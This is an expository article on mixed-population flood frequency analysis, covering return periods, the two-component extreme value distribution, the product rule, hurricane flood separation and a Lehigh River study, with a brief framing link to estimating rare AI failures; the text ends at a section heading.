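# Mixed-population flood frequency analysis and its lessons for estimating rare AI failures

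## How flood frequency is estimated and why one curve is assumed

Hydrologists use flood frequency analysis to estimate how often a river will rise above a given flow. Engineers use the estimates to size bridges, culverts and dam spillways, and governments use them to draw floodplain maps. Most of these uses require estimates of floods rarer than any in the local record, so the analyst fits a curve to the measured floods and extends it. Mixed-population flood frequency analysis deals with rivers whose floods have more than one cause, such as melting snow in spring and thunderstorms in summer. On such a river, a single curve can fit the ordinary floods well but give wrong estimates for the rare ones. Estimating rare AI failures poses a related problem, because it also involves extending a curve past what has been observed, and different kinds of input may cause the failures.

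### From a gauge record to a 100-year flood

Flood frequency is usually estimated from the annual maximum series, the largest flood peak of each year at one gauge, so sixty years of measurement give sixty values. The return period of a flow is one divided by the chance that it is exceeded in any one year. The 100-year flood therefore has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, whatever happened the year before, although the name misleads some people into expecting one exactly every 100 years. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the US federal manual also known as Bulletin 17C, gives the chance of at least one exceedance in n years as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the yearly chance. For the 100-year flood, this is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and 63% over a century.

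The analyst first ranks the annual peaks from largest to smallest and uses each peak's rank to give it a rough yearly chance of being equalled or exceeded. In the simplest version, the i-th largest of n peaks gets the chance i/(n + 1). England and colleagues apply this ranking step to the Moose River at Victory, Vermont, which has 68 annual peaks from 1947 to 2014. The largest, 4,940 cubic feet per second (about 140 cubic metres per second), gets a chance of 1 in 69, so the 100-year flood, with a chance of 1 in 100, lies beyond the range of the ranked peaks.

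Rank is also a poor guide to how rare the largest flood is. In June 1965, Plum Creek in Colorado reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, while the second-largest peak at that gauge was 4,430. The record covers less than 50 years, so rank alone would make the 1965 flood a 50-year event or less. According to England and colleagues, historical and geological evidence indicates that it may be the largest in more than 900 years.

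To get past the end of the ranking, the analyst fits a distribution. For the Moose River, England and colleagues take the base-10 logarithms of the 68 peaks and compute three numbers:

- the mean, 3.3286, which corresponds to a flood of about 2,130 cubic feet per second;
- the standard deviation, 0.1403;
- the skew, a measure of lopsidedness, 0.421.

The skew is the hardest parameter to estimate, because one or two extreme floods can change it substantially in a record of this length. The estimate therefore uses the average of the river's own skew, 0.397, and a regional skew of 0.44 that other researchers had estimated from many gauges. The flow that has a chance p of being exceeded in any year is 10 raised to the power (mean + K × standard deviation), where K depends on p and the skew. For a 1% chance, K is about 2.6, which gives a 100-year flood of 4,957 cubic feet per second.

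The 95% confidence limits on that figure are 4,131 and 7,735. For the 500-year flood, the estimate is 6,313 and the limits are 4,929 and 12,850, so the upper limit is about double the estimate. These limits reflect the error from having only 68 years of data, assuming the chosen type of curve is right. If it is the wrong type, the true value can lie well outside them.

### The standard curves and the shape parameter

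Four distributions account for most of the work on floods. The generalized extreme value distribution describes yearly maxima. It gives the chance that the year's largest flood stays below x as

F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, the behaviour of the tail. The Gumbel distribution is the special case in which ξ is zero, and the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. The generalized Pareto distribution describes all floods above a chosen threshold u, however many a year brings. It gives the chance that such a flood exceeds x as [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

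In the log-Pearson III distribution, which was fitted to the Moose River, the logarithms of the peaks follow a three-parameter curve called Pearson III. US federal guidance has recommended this distribution since 1967. The skew of the logarithms acts as a shape parameter, so the fitted floods have an upper limit when the skew is negative but not when it is positive.

When the shape parameter is negative, the tail is bounded and no flood can exceed a fixed ceiling. When it is zero, the tail is exponential, and each tenfold increase in return period raises the flood by the same amount. When it is positive, the tail is heavy, and each tenfold increase raises the flood by more than the one before. The table shows the effect on a generalized Pareto curve for a river that crosses the threshold once a year on average, with heights above the threshold in units of σ.

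| Shape parameter | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (ceiling at 5.0) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 14.9 |

The heaviest of these tails is about 1.6 times as high as the bounded one at ten years and four times as high at a thousand years. A few decades of record contain several floods near the ten-year level and usually none near the thousand-year level, so hydrologists must estimate the shape from data in the range where it has the least effect.

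The argument for the generalized extreme value curve comes from extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of independent draws from one distribution approaches a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that limit is a generalized extreme value distribution. A similar result leads to the generalized Pareto curve for exceedances of a high threshold. But both results describe limits, and a river may produce only a handful of real floods in a year. If floods have two causes, the one with the heavier tail eventually dominates, but perhaps only at flows larger than any the gauge has recorded.

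Log-Pearson III has no such theorem behind it. England and colleagues acknowledge that flood records "do not fit any one specific known statistical distribution", and that hydrologists pick a reasonable one to make the problem tractable. They defend log-Pearson III on its flexibility and its performance in tests.

England and colleagues also warn that when any curve is fitted to the logarithms of a whole record, the smallest yearly peaks can bend its upper end, even though they carry no useful information about how large a great flood will be. On Orestimba Creek in California, 12 of 82 annual peaks were zero. A statistical test flagged all 30 peaks below 782 cubic feet per second as a possible distortion, and England and colleagues kept only the fact that those years had been low. In their account, any influence of the small floods on the upper tail comes from the assumed formula and has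 no hydrological validity. The same objection applies to a river where snow causes the common floods and hurricanes cause the rare ones, because the common floods still mostly determine the curve.

### The identical-distribution assumption

A fit of this kind treats the annual peaks as independent, meaning that one year's peak carries no information about the next year's, and identically distributed, meaning that every peak comes from the same distribution. In *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies*, the US Geological Survey, which runs the national network of stream gauges, describes the assumption in physical terms, as similar processes producing the largest flood each year.

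A river with several flood types can meet the first condition but not the second. A flood type is a class of floods with one physical cause, such as snowmelt, rainfall, rain-on-snow or tropical cyclone. Suppose the 1990 peak came from melting snow and the 1991 peak from a hurricane. Neither peak helps predict the other, but they come from populations with different typical sizes and tails. Hydrologists call such a record a mixed population.

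If chance picks the cause of each year's largest flood with fixed odds, the annual peaks still come from one overall distribution, a mixture of the distributions for the two causes. But that mixture need not look like a Gumbel or a log-Pearson III curve, so a three-parameter curve fitted to it may follow the middle and miss the tail. Hirschboeck (1987) names Potter, writing in 1958, as one of the first to discuss the evidence, which included "dogleg" frequency curves. In these, the plotted peaks follow one slope through the common floods and then a steeper one through the rarer floods.

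Even the Moose River, the simplest worked example in the federal manual, shows a hint of this. Of its 68 peaks, 53 fell in March, April or May, when snow melts in northern Vermont. Only four fell in June, July or August, but two of those are the largest floods on record: 4,940 on 1 July 1973 and 4,536 on 6 August 1995. Two floods are too few to settle the matter, and rain probably swelled many of the spring peaks as well. Still, an engineer estimating the 500-year flood there would have reason to ask whether it is more likely to come in April or in August, and the single fitted curve does not distinguish floods by season.

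Engineers keep the single-curve assumption for practical reasons. Splitting 68 peaks by cause can leave only a handful of the type that matters most, and someone has to find out what caused each flood, sometimes from weather maps many decades old. Agencies also want estimates to be consistent from one river to the next. Christensen and Hayes of the US Army Corps of Engineers write in *Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis* that most studies can fit one log-Pearson III curve to all the observed annual peaks. Federal guidance allows separate curves when the causes are distinct, but gives little instruction on how to fit them.

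### Why flood types differ

The supply of heat puts a practical limit on how much snow can melt in a day. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334,000 joules, and a kilogram of water spread over a square metre is one millimetre deep. A snowpack that absorbs a net 200 watts per square metre, averaged over a day and night, therefore produces roughly 50 millimetres of melt per day. Warm, humid wind can add to that, but the heat supply is still limited, and so is the amount of water in the snowpack. Snowmelt floods therefore tend to come every year at similar sizes, and the distribution of their sizes tends to have a short or bounded tail.

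Rain has no comparable local limit. A storm draws water vapour from a region far larger than the valley it falls on, and when it stalls, or when mountains force moist air upward, it can drop several hundred millimetres in a day. Most years have no such storm, so the year's largest rain flood may usually be smaller than the snowmelt flood but several times larger in a few years, which is the pattern of a heavy tail. Tropical cyclones are an extreme example because many rivers within their reach go years without one. When rain falls on snow, the melt adds to the rain, and the resulting floods can be as large as those from rain alone.

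### Two ways to combine flood types

Hydrologists who separate the types must put them back together, because a bridge owner wants one chance of flooding, whatever the cause. An additive mixture does this by assigning each annual peak to a type by weight. If a share w of the annual peaks comes from snowmelt and the rest from rain, the chance that the year's peak stays below x is

F(x) = w·F₁(x) + (1 − w)·F₂(x).

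Here F₁ describes the annual peaks that came from snowmelt. It excludes any snowmelt flood that was smaller than a rain flood in the same year.

The product rule starts from a different set of data: the largest flood of each type in every year, including those that were not the year's largest overall. Call them M₁ and M₂. The annual peak is the larger of the two, and it stays below x only if both do. If the types are independent, the chance of both is the chance of one times the chance of the other:

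P(annual peak ≤ x) = P(M₁ ≤ x) × P(M₂ ≤ x) = F₁(x)·F₂(x).

F₁ and F₂ now describe the yearly maximum of each type. If a type does not occur every year, its F includes the probability of a year without one, because such a year counts as staying below x. The two-component extreme value distribution, which hydrologists developed for Italian rivers, is a product of this kind.

If two independent flood types each exceed a certain level once in 200 years, each has a 0.995 chance of staying below it in any year. The chance that both stay below it is 0.995 × 0.995 = 0.990025, so the river exceeds the level with a yearly chance of 0.009975, or about once in 100 years. Putting the same figures into the additive formula would wrongly give a 200-year flood, because a weighted average of 0.005 and 0.005 is 0.005 whatever the weights. Both formulas are sound, but the first uses the chance that a type's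 yearly maximum exceeds the level, while the additive formula uses the chance that an annual peak assigned to that type exceeds it.

When the tails differ, the product rule also shows which type of flood matters most at high levels. If snowmelt floods exceed a high level once in 10,000 years and rain floods exceed it once in 100, floods of either type exceed it about once in 99 years. Snowmelt adds little to the risk at this level, even if it produced nearly every peak in the record.

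Independence between the types is also an assumption, and it does not always hold. A wet year, for example, can build a deep snowpack and also leave the ground soaked for later storms. With two types, the resulting error is limited. However they depend on each other, the chance that at least one exceeds the level is between the larger of the two separate chances and their sum, so in the example of two 200-year floods, the true return period is between 100 and 200 years. An error in the shape of the rarer type's tail has no such limit, and that type usually has the fewest floods from which to estimate it.

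## Italian rivers and the two-component extreme value distribution

The product rule needs a separate curve for each flood type, but many gauge records contain only the annual peaks, not their causes. In the early 1980s, the Italian hydrologists Rossi, Fiorentino and Versace developed the two-component extreme value distribution (TCEV), whose components an analyst can estimate from the annual peaks alone. In *Two-Component Extreme Value Distribution for Flood Frequency Analysis* (1984), they tested it on annual maximum series from 39 Italian basins.

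### Too many outliers for one curve

The 1984 work started from a simpler model, in which floods arrive at random at a constant average rate and their sizes all follow one exponential distribution. The largest flood of the year then follows a Gumbel distribution, which has two parameters. On the Italian rivers, too many of the observed floods were outliers under this model, and the skewness of the records varied too much from river to river for the model to explain.

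Bad luck may explain an extreme flood on one river, such as Plum Creek in 1965, but it is a poor explanation for extreme floods across a whole region. Suppose 39 rivers each had 40 years of record, for a total of 1,560 annual peaks. If the fitted curves were right, one or two of those peaks, on average, would exceed the 1,000-year flood for their river, even if one storm can flood several rivers at once. If the count is much higher, the curves are wrong in the tail, however well they fit the other peaks.

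A similar argument uses skewness, which is about 1.14 for every Gumbel distribution, whatever its location and scale. If all 39 rivers followed Gumbel distributions, the skewness computed from their records would differ only because short records are noisy. Rossi and colleagues found more variation than this noise could explain.

One remedy would have been to add a third parameter, since the skewness of a generalized extreme value distribution changes with its shape parameter. Rossi and colleagues instead kept the exponentially distributed flood sizes and random arrivals, but dropped the assumption that all floods on a river come from the same distribution.

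### Deriving the distribution

Suppose a river has a common type of flood that occurs λ₁ times a year on average. If these floods happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ₁). Their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean θ₁, so each flood has a chance e^(−q/θ₁) of exceeding a flow q.

Common floods larger than q also arrive at random, but at the lower average rate of λ₁e^(−q/θ₁) a year. The chance that a year has none of them is therefore exp(−λ₁e^(−q/θ₁)), which is also the chance that the year's largest common flood stays below q.

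The same steps apply to a second, rarer type with yearly rate λ₂ and mean size θ₂. If the two types are independent, the product rule gives the chance that the annual peak stays below q:

F(q) = exp(−λ₁e^(−q/θ₁) − λ₂e^(−q/θ₂)).

Each of the two factors is a Gumbel curve with scale θ and location θ ln λ. If both types have the same mean size, the two terms merge and the formula becomes an ordinary Gumbel distribution with rate λ₁ + λ₂, so the older model is a special case of the new one.

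Rossi and colleagues describe individual floods as a mixture of two exponential components. A flood picked at random from the record is of the common type with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is a mixture weight. Ta, Valdes-Abellan and colleagues (2026), in *A New Proposal for Optimizing Maximum Hydrological Events Fitting with Flexible TCEV*, write the TCEV as a product of two Gumbel curves. This is consistent with the mixture because the product describes the largest flood of each year.

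The formula also settles which type matters most at high flows. Above a flow q, rare floods outnumber common ones by the ratio

(λ₂/λ₁) × e^(q/θ₁ − q/θ₂).

If θ₂ is larger than θ₁, the exponent grows with q and the ratio has no upper limit. However small λ₂ is, the rare type causes most of the floods above a certain flow. Totaro, Kuczera and Iacobellis (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit, identifiability and extrapolation*, state formally that the right tail of the TCEV converges to the Gumbel curve of the component with the larger θ.

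A Gumbel plot has the flow on the vertical axis and −ln(−ln F) on the horizontal axis, so a Gumbel distribution appears as a straight line with slope θ. The TCEV starts close to a line with slope θ₁ and then turns upward towards a line with slope θ₂. Potter discussed this "dogleg" in 1958, and the derivation shows how two ordinary exponential distributions can produce it.

### A worked example

The river in this example is invented. Its common floods occur ten times a year on average and have a mean size of 100 cubic metres per second (m³/s). Its rare floods occur once in five years on average, with a mean of 400 m³/s. In the notation above, λ₁ = 10, θ₁ = 100, λ₂ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 400.

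The two types contribute equally where 10e^(−q/100) = 0.2e^(−q/400). Taking logarithms gives q = ln(50)/0.0075, or about 522 m³/s, which is close to the river's 10-year flood. Halving the rare type's frequency would raise this crossing point by only 92 m³/s.

The table gives the flood in m³/s at four return periods. The last column gives the share of floods above the true level (third column) that are of the rare type. The single Gumbel curve has the same mean (328) and standard deviation (211) as the river's true annual peaks.

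| Return period (years) | Common type alone | Both types (true) | Single Gumbel curve | Rare type's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 267 | 282 | 293 | 14% |
| 10 | 455 | 526 | 602 | 51% |
| 100 | 690 | 1,199 | 988 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 921 | 2,119 | 1,367 | over 99.9% |

Suppose a town considers only the common floods and builds a wall for their 100-year level, 690 m³/s. Common floods exceed that flow at a rate of 0.010 a year and rare floods at a rate of 0.036, so together they overtop the wall about every 22 years. Common floods alone exceed 921 m³/s once in 1,000 years, but the two types together exceed it about every 48 years, so an analyst who knew only the common type would soon see a flood that looked like an outlier.

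The single Gumbel curve does better at 100 years, because the rare floods have enlarged the standard deviation used to fit it. But it overestimates the 10-year flood by 14% and underestimates the 100-year flood by 18% and the 1,000-year flood by 35%. A few decades of data allow a fair check only up to the 10-year flood, and an engineer who checked the curve there would conclude that it errs on the safe side.

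The annual peaks of this river have a skewness of 3.7, more than three times the Gumbel value, but one record contains little evidence about the rare component that makes the skewness so high. In 50 years the river would have about 500 common floods and ten rare ones, and only about five of the rare ones would be the largest flood of their year. An analyst with only the annual peaks would have to estimate λ₂ and θ₂ from those five, without knowing which they were.

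### Adding rates instead of chances

The calculation for the wall added two yearly rates, 0.010 and 0.036, although the product rule multiplies probabilities. Hydrologists have a formula that connects the two ways of counting. The average recurrence interval, ARI, is the mean time between floods above a given level, and it counts every such flood, including several in one year. The return period T counts only years in which the annual peak exceeds the level. Langbein's formula, published in 1949, relates them:

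1/T = 1 − exp(−1/ARI).

The invented river's 2-year flood has an average recurrence interval (ARI) of only 1.44 years, because some years bring more than one flood above that level. For rare floods, the gap between the return period T and the ARI shrinks to half a year, which makes no practical difference at the 100-year level.

Langbein's derivation assumes a single Poisson process with a constant rate. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, asked what happens when several flood types contribute, each with its own rate. Independent Poisson processes combine into another Poisson process whose rate is the sum of theirs. For two types this gives

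1/ARI = 1/ARI₁ + 1/ARI₂,

and the formula linking ARI to T keeps its original form. The result agrees with the product rule, because multiplying exp(−r₁) by exp(−r₂) gives exp(−(r₁ + r₂)). It also requires nothing of the flood sizes. The rates add whether the tails are exponential, bounded or heavy, so this part of the TCEV would survive if the exponential assumption turned out to be wrong.

Dell'Aira and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in fitting a single distribution to a mixed population, and that Langbein's formula then only carries the resulting error into the ARI. For the invented river, the single Gumbel curve puts the 100-year flood at 988 m³/s, and Langbein's formula correctly converts 100 years into an ARI of 99.5 years. But the river exceeds 988 m³/s about every 58 years, so both intervals are wrong.

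The sum is valid only if the types are independent and each flood belongs to just one type. A flood from rain falling on melting snow would break the second condition if the analyst recognised only "rain" and "snowmelt", so such floods need a type of their own. Floods may also cluster in certain years, as they do on many rivers in dry regions, and then the counts are no longer Poisson. Dell'Aira and colleagues derive a more general formula for that case, in which clustering matters mainly for frequent floods. If floods average one a year but the variance of the yearly count is 1.8 times the mean, the return period rises from 1.6 to 1.9 years. With the same tendency to cluster, a flood with an ARI of 100 years has a return period of 100.9 years instead of 100.5.

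### Pooling rivers to find the rare component

Rossi and colleagues estimated the four parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed peaks most probable. They warned in 1984 that the estimates from a single river are very uncertain, especially for the rarer component. In *Regional flood frequency estimation using the two-component extreme value distribution*, Fiorentino, Versace and Rossi (1985) concluded that an analyst needs data from the whole region even for a river with its own gauge.

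Some algebra shows what the rivers of a region can share. Write the flow as q = θ₁(ln λ₁ + y), so that y measures it in units of θ₁ from a starting point particular to the river. The distribution of the annual peak then becomes

F = exp(−e^(−y) − λ\*e^(−y/θ\*)),

where θ\* = θ₂/θ₁ and λ\* = λ₂/λ₁^(1/θ\*). Only two parameters remain. Skewness does not change when every value shifts by a constant or doubles in size, so it depends on θ\* and λ\* alone. A small stream and a large river can have the same pair, and if they do, they have the same skewness. For the invented river, θ\* is 4 and λ\* is about 0.11.

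Once the analyst has estimated those two numbers from the region, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) depends only on λ₁. The mean flood then fixes the scale. The analyst can therefore estimate in stages, using the most rivers for the quantities that are hardest to measure. *A hierarchical approach to regional flood frequency analysis* (Gabriele and Arnell, 1991) describes such a procedure, which estimates the parameters that control skewness from a large region and those that control the coefficient of variation from smaller areas within it. The paper shows that this subdivision can make flood estimates more precise, and applies the same idea to the generalized extreme value distribution.

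Pooling 39 rivers like the invented one, each with 50 years of record, would give the analyst about 190 annual peaks of the rare type instead of five. These peaks would not all be independent, because one large storm can produce the annual peak on several neighbouring rivers.

Pooling also assumes that the rare storms hit every valley in the region about equally often, and a single valley's record may be too short to check this. The regional fit will make the tail too high for a valley that these storms seldom reach and too low for one that they hit unusually often.

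Rossi and colleagues used one set of regional parameters for the two-component model and compared its predictions with the 39 Italian records. The model closely reproduced both the spread of skewness between rivers and the distribution of the largest floods, which the Gumbel model had failed to match. This is encouraging, but the parameters came from the same 39 records, so the comparison did not test the model on new rivers. Other flexible distributions might also have done as well.

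Fiorentino and colleagues found that the fitted regional curve steepens as the derivation predicts. When plotted against the logarithm of the return period, the estimated flood rises much faster at long return periods than at short ones. In the invented example, the 100-year flood is 673 m³/s larger than the 10-year flood, and the 1,000-year flood is 920 m³/s larger than the 100-year flood. Common floods alone would add only about 230 m³/s for each tenfold increase in return period.

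### The 1986 exchange and the simulation tests

Beran, Hosking and Arnell published a comment on the 1984 paper in *Water Resources Research* in 1986, and Rossi, Fiorentino and Versace (1986) responded directly after it in *Reply to “Comment on ‘Two-Component Extreme Value Distribution for Flood Frequency Analysis’”*. The comment gave formulas for the distribution's moments, such as its mean and variance, and for a related set of quantities called probability-weighted moments. Hydrologists could use these instead of maximum likelihood to fit the distribution.

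Their derivation required θ₂ to be larger than θ₁, whereas the original formulation labelled the components by frequency, with λ₁ larger than λ₂. A rule is needed because swapping the labels leaves the formula unchanged. Ordering by mean size ensures that component 2 always controls the far tail. With ordering by frequency alone, component 2 can be both rarer and smaller, in which case it has no influence on the largest floods.

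In experiments from 1988 that Totaro and colleagues summarise, Arnell and Beran tried to fit the TCEV with L-moments, summary statistics computed from weighted averages of the ranked data. They found no solution for 41% of the simulated records based on British rivers and 9% of those based on Italian rivers. The TCEV can produce only certain combinations of L-moments, and many of the samples fell outside that range. Maximum likelihood gave a solution every time, although an estimate from a short record can still be poor.

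Arnell and Gabriele (1988), in *The performance of the two-component extreme value distribution in regional flood frequency analysis*, tested the regional procedure on computer-generated records. In a simulation the experimenter chooses the true distribution, or "parent", and so can measure the error of each estimate. They examined regional curves, which express each flood as a multiple of the mean annual flood, and also curves for individual sites. The results depended heavily on the parent:

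- When the parent was a TCEV, the estimates had little bias but varied widely from one simulated data set to the next.
- The same was true for a Wakeby parent, a flexible five-parameter distribution that hydrologists often use to generate artificial floods.
- When the parent was a generalized extreme value distribution, the estimates were very biased.

Low bias means that the errors average out over many data sets, but an engineer who has only one data set may still get an estimate that is far too high or far too low. Arnell and Gabriele also found that the procedure got considerably worse as the samples became smaller, but its worst results were less bad than those of the other methods they tried.

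The bias under a generalized extreme value parent is a harder problem than the variability, because more data from the same range of floods would not necessarily remove it. For the invented river, a generalized extreme value curve with a shape parameter of 0.37 passes exactly through the 2-year, 10-year and 100-year floods. At 1,000 years that curve gives about 2,760 m³/s, while the TCEV gives 2,119. At 10,000 years they give about 6,400 and 3,040. Since the two curves differ mainly beyond the range of an ordinary record, an analyst would need information from outside the data, such as knowledge of the storms, to choose between them.

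### Reading two causes into one record

The Italian hydrologists discouraged fitting the TCEV to one river at a time, but others have since done so where the record seemed long enough or the bend in the plot seemed clear enough. Totaro and colleagues cite a 2001 New Zealand study by Connell and Pearson that found distinct doglegs at individual sites, and they developed a Bayesian method for single records. In Mexico, Campos-Aranda (2021) applies the distribution to basins where local storms cause many of the floods and widespread, long-lasting cyclonic rains cause a small number of very large ones. The case for two components is stronger there because the two kinds of storm give a reason to expect them before anyone looks at the plot.

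Without such a reason, the analyst needs a rule for deciding whether a bend is real. Ta and colleagues propose one in a June 2026 preprint. They plot the annual peaks on Gumbel axes and fit two straight segments, placing the break where the total error is smallest. They use the TCEV only if the upper segment is more than 1.5 times as steep as the lower one (with flow on the vertical axis) and other evidence points to two kinds of flood.

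The requirement for other evidence matters because the slope test alone would often find a bend in data from a single population. The upper segment may contain as few as three peaks, and the largest peaks are very unevenly spaced. In a 50-year record from one Gumbel distribution, a line from the third-largest peak to the largest is more than 1.5 times as steep as the true line about a third of the time. Searching for the best breakpoint can only make false bends more common.

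Ta and colleagues then adjust the four parameters to fit the plotted points, giving more weight to the higher ones. They report that this outperforms three existing ways of fitting the TCEV. On simulated data it was about as accurate in the tail as a generalized Pareto fit to the highest peaks, and clearly better than Gumbel and generalized extreme value fits. But the method measures error as a difference in cumulative probability, so mistaking a 200-year flood for a 100-year flood counts as an error of only 0.005. The strongest of their three weightings gives the largest peak about three times the average weight. Errors among the ordinary floods can therefore still strongly influence the fit.

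Bardsley (2016), in *Cautionary note on multi-component flood distributions for annual maxima*, warns against inferring two physical causes from a good fit. He fitted a product of two Gumbel curves to 63 annual peaks from the Orari River in New Zealand. The fit was good, but the most likely value of the component with the smaller mean was close to zero flow. Because a Gumbel curve extends below zero, such a component can generate negative floods, which are physically impossible. In a constructed example with a component centred exactly on zero, Bardsley calculated a 37% chance of this.

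In these cases, the second component improves the match to the smallest annual peaks but has little effect on the largest. Bardsley accepts that the product may still be useful as a flexible four-parameter curve. He objects to treating the fit as evidence that the river has two kinds of flood.

The Poisson version of the TCEV avoids negative flows by treating the probability below zero as the chance of a year without that type of flood. In the invented river, the rare component corresponds to a Gumbel curve centred on −644 m³/s. The curve has 82% of its probability below zero, which in the Poisson version means that 82% of years have no rare flood. The analyst still has to check whether the fitted rates are plausible. If the fitted rate of common floods on some river were one a year, for example, 37% of years would have no common flood, and a hydrologist who knew the river could judge whether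 that was true.

Annual peaks alone are not enough to answer that kind of question. Bardsley notes that when the season or the way the water ran off identifies each flood's type, hydrologists can fit each component to its own floods instead of inferring both from one list of maxima.

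## Hurricane floods in the eastern United States and federal guidance

On rivers near the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, engineers can often identify hurricane floods by comparing the dates of flood peaks with past storm tracks. They can then fit separate curves to hurricane floods and other floods, without having to detect the two groups in an unlabelled list of annual peaks. Federal guidance has allowed this since 1976, and the US Army Corps of Engineers has had a written procedure since 1982, but fitting a single curve to all floods is still the normal practice, according to Christensen and Hayes.

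### The 1982 Corps procedure

In 1976, the US Water Resources Council (USWRC) issued a new edition of the federal flood manual, *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency Bulletin 17*. Its passage on mixed populations gives two examples of regions where hydrologists had already separated floods by cause. In California's Sierra Nevada, they had studied the rain floods of November to March separately from the snowmelt floods of April to July. Along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, they had in some cases separated hurricane floods from other floods, which improved the estimates. The passage also describes an abnormally large skew and an abnormal change of slope in the frequency curve as signs of a mixed record.

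Six years later, the Corps published a procedure for the hurricane case. Morris (1982), in *Mixed-Population Frequency Analysis*, a 52-page training document, covers these steps:

1. Sort the annual peaks into hurricane and non-hurricane floods.
2. Fit one standard curve to the unsorted peaks.
3. Fit a separate curve to each group, using a special method if the series is truncated, meaning that it lacks the floods below some level.
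4. Combine the two curves into one.
5. Calculate confidence limits for the combined curve.

Morris adds that the methods apply equally well to other causes, such as rainfall and snowmelt.

Hurricane floods usually form a truncated series. A list of annual peaks includes a hurricane flood only if it was the largest flood of its year, so many of the smaller ones are missing. Most years may also have no hurricane flood at all. A common remedy is to fit a curve to the hurricane floods alone and then scale it by how often they occur:

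yearly chance of a hurricane flood above q = (share of years with a hurricane flood) × (chance that a hurricane flood exceeds q).

The product rule then combines this chance with the one for non-hurricane floods.

In an invented example, the logarithms of a river's largest non-hurricane flood each year have a mean of 4.00, a standard deviation of 0.20 and no skew, so a typical year brings a flood of about 10,000 cubic feet per second (cfs). A hurricane flood occurs in one year out of eight. The logarithms of the hurricane floods have a mean of 4.20, a standard deviation of 0.35 and no skew. A typical hurricane flood is only about 60% larger than a typical non-hurricane flood, but hurricane floods vary much more in size.

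| Flow (cfs) | Yearly chance, non-hurricane | Chance that a hurricane flood exceeds it | Yearly chance, hurricane | Yearly chance, either type | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.6% | 38.6% | 4.8% | 11.1% | 9 |
| 30,000 | 0.85% | 21.4% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 29 |
| 40,000 | 0.13% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 50,000 | 0.02% | 7.7% | 0.96% | 0.99% | 101 |

Non-hurricane floods account for more than half of the risk at 20,000 cfs, but hurricanes account for nearly 98% of it at 50,000 cfs, which is close to the 100-year flood. A single log-Pearson III curve with the same mean, standard deviation and skew as the river's annual peaks would overestimate the 10-year flood by 5% and underestimate the 100-year flood by 9% and the 500-year flood by 22%.

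On the invented river, the list of annual peaks would omit about three in ten hurricane floods because a larger non-hurricane flood occurred in the same year, but it would omit fewer than one in 4,000 of those above 50,000 cfs. Splitting the annual peaks therefore keeps almost all of the hurricane floods that matter for the 100-year estimate, although the analyst must allow for the missing small ones when fitting the curve.

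The small number of hurricane floods is a more serious problem. This river would have about ten hurricane floods in 80 years, and with ten floods the estimated standard deviation of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.08. If everything else were known exactly, estimating the standard deviation one standard error too low would put the 100-year flood at about 40,000 cfs, and one standard error too high would put it at about 64,000 cfs. That range is much wider than the 9% error of the single curve. Sorting removes a bias, but on a single river it can add uncertainty larger than that bias.

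Murphy (2001), in *Evaluation of Mixed-Population Flood-Frequency Analysis*, tested separate curves for tropical cyclone floods, ice-jam release floods, and "ordinary" floods in Massachusetts. Murphy measured how closely each curve matched the ranked peaks and found that a single distribution fitted the mixed records poorly.

### Three flood types on the Lehigh River

The Lehigh River drains about 1,300 square miles of eastern Pennsylvania and flows into the Delaware. Breverman (2023), in *Mixed Populations Flood Frequency Analysis in the Mid-Atlantic Region*, estimated flood frequencies at five gauges on the river, with and without sorting the floods by cause. Two Corps dams, completed in 1961 and 1972, have changed the river's floods, so Breverman first used a routing model to estimate what the flows would have been without them.

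Breverman then wrote an automatic procedure that assigns each flood to one of three types:

- A flood is a tropical cyclone flood if the track of a cyclone or its remnants passed within 250 km of the gauge within d days of the flood.
- Otherwise, it is a rain-on-snow flood if the snowpack lost more than 10 mm of water in the d days before it.
- All other floods are rainfall floods.

The number of days, d, is 5 plus the natural logarithm of the drainage area in square miles, rounded up. It ranges from 10 days at the gauge with the smallest drainage area to 13 at the gauge with the largest, because water takes longer to collect from a larger area.

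In their 2011 work on mixture distributions in the eastern United States, Smith, Villarini and Baeck counted a flood as a cyclone flood if the storm passed within 500 km during a two-week window centred on the flood peak. Breverman chose the shorter distance because it better matched a manual classification based on monthly government storm reports from 1959 to 2018.

The automatic procedure identified every cyclone flood in the hand-classified set. Breverman had used the same set to choose the distance and the snowmelt threshold, so this result is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on other floods would be. The procedure disagreed with the storm reports more often on whether a flood was rain-on-snow or rainfall. The snow data for the years before 1981 came from a grid so coarse that two cells covered the whole basin.

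Rainfall caused 50–70% of the floods above the chosen thresholds, rain-on-snow 25–40% and tropical cyclones only 5–10%. Yet cyclones produced some of the largest floods at every gauge. At the two gauges furthest downstream, the largest flood on record came from non-cyclone rainfall.

Four of the five gauges had fewer than ten cyclone floods, too few for a reliable fit. Pooling the gauges would not have helped, because the same storms had flooded all of them. Breverman therefore fitted curves to the rainfall and rain-on-snow floods but used the ranks of the observed cyclone floods to estimate how often they occur, then combined the three types with the product rule.

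Breverman did not add simulated storms to make up for rare cyclones the record might lack, and did not extend the combined curve beyond the largest observed cyclone flood. Breverman thought extending it further would require rainfall statistics and a model of how the basin turns rain into river flow.

### How much of the difference comes from sorting

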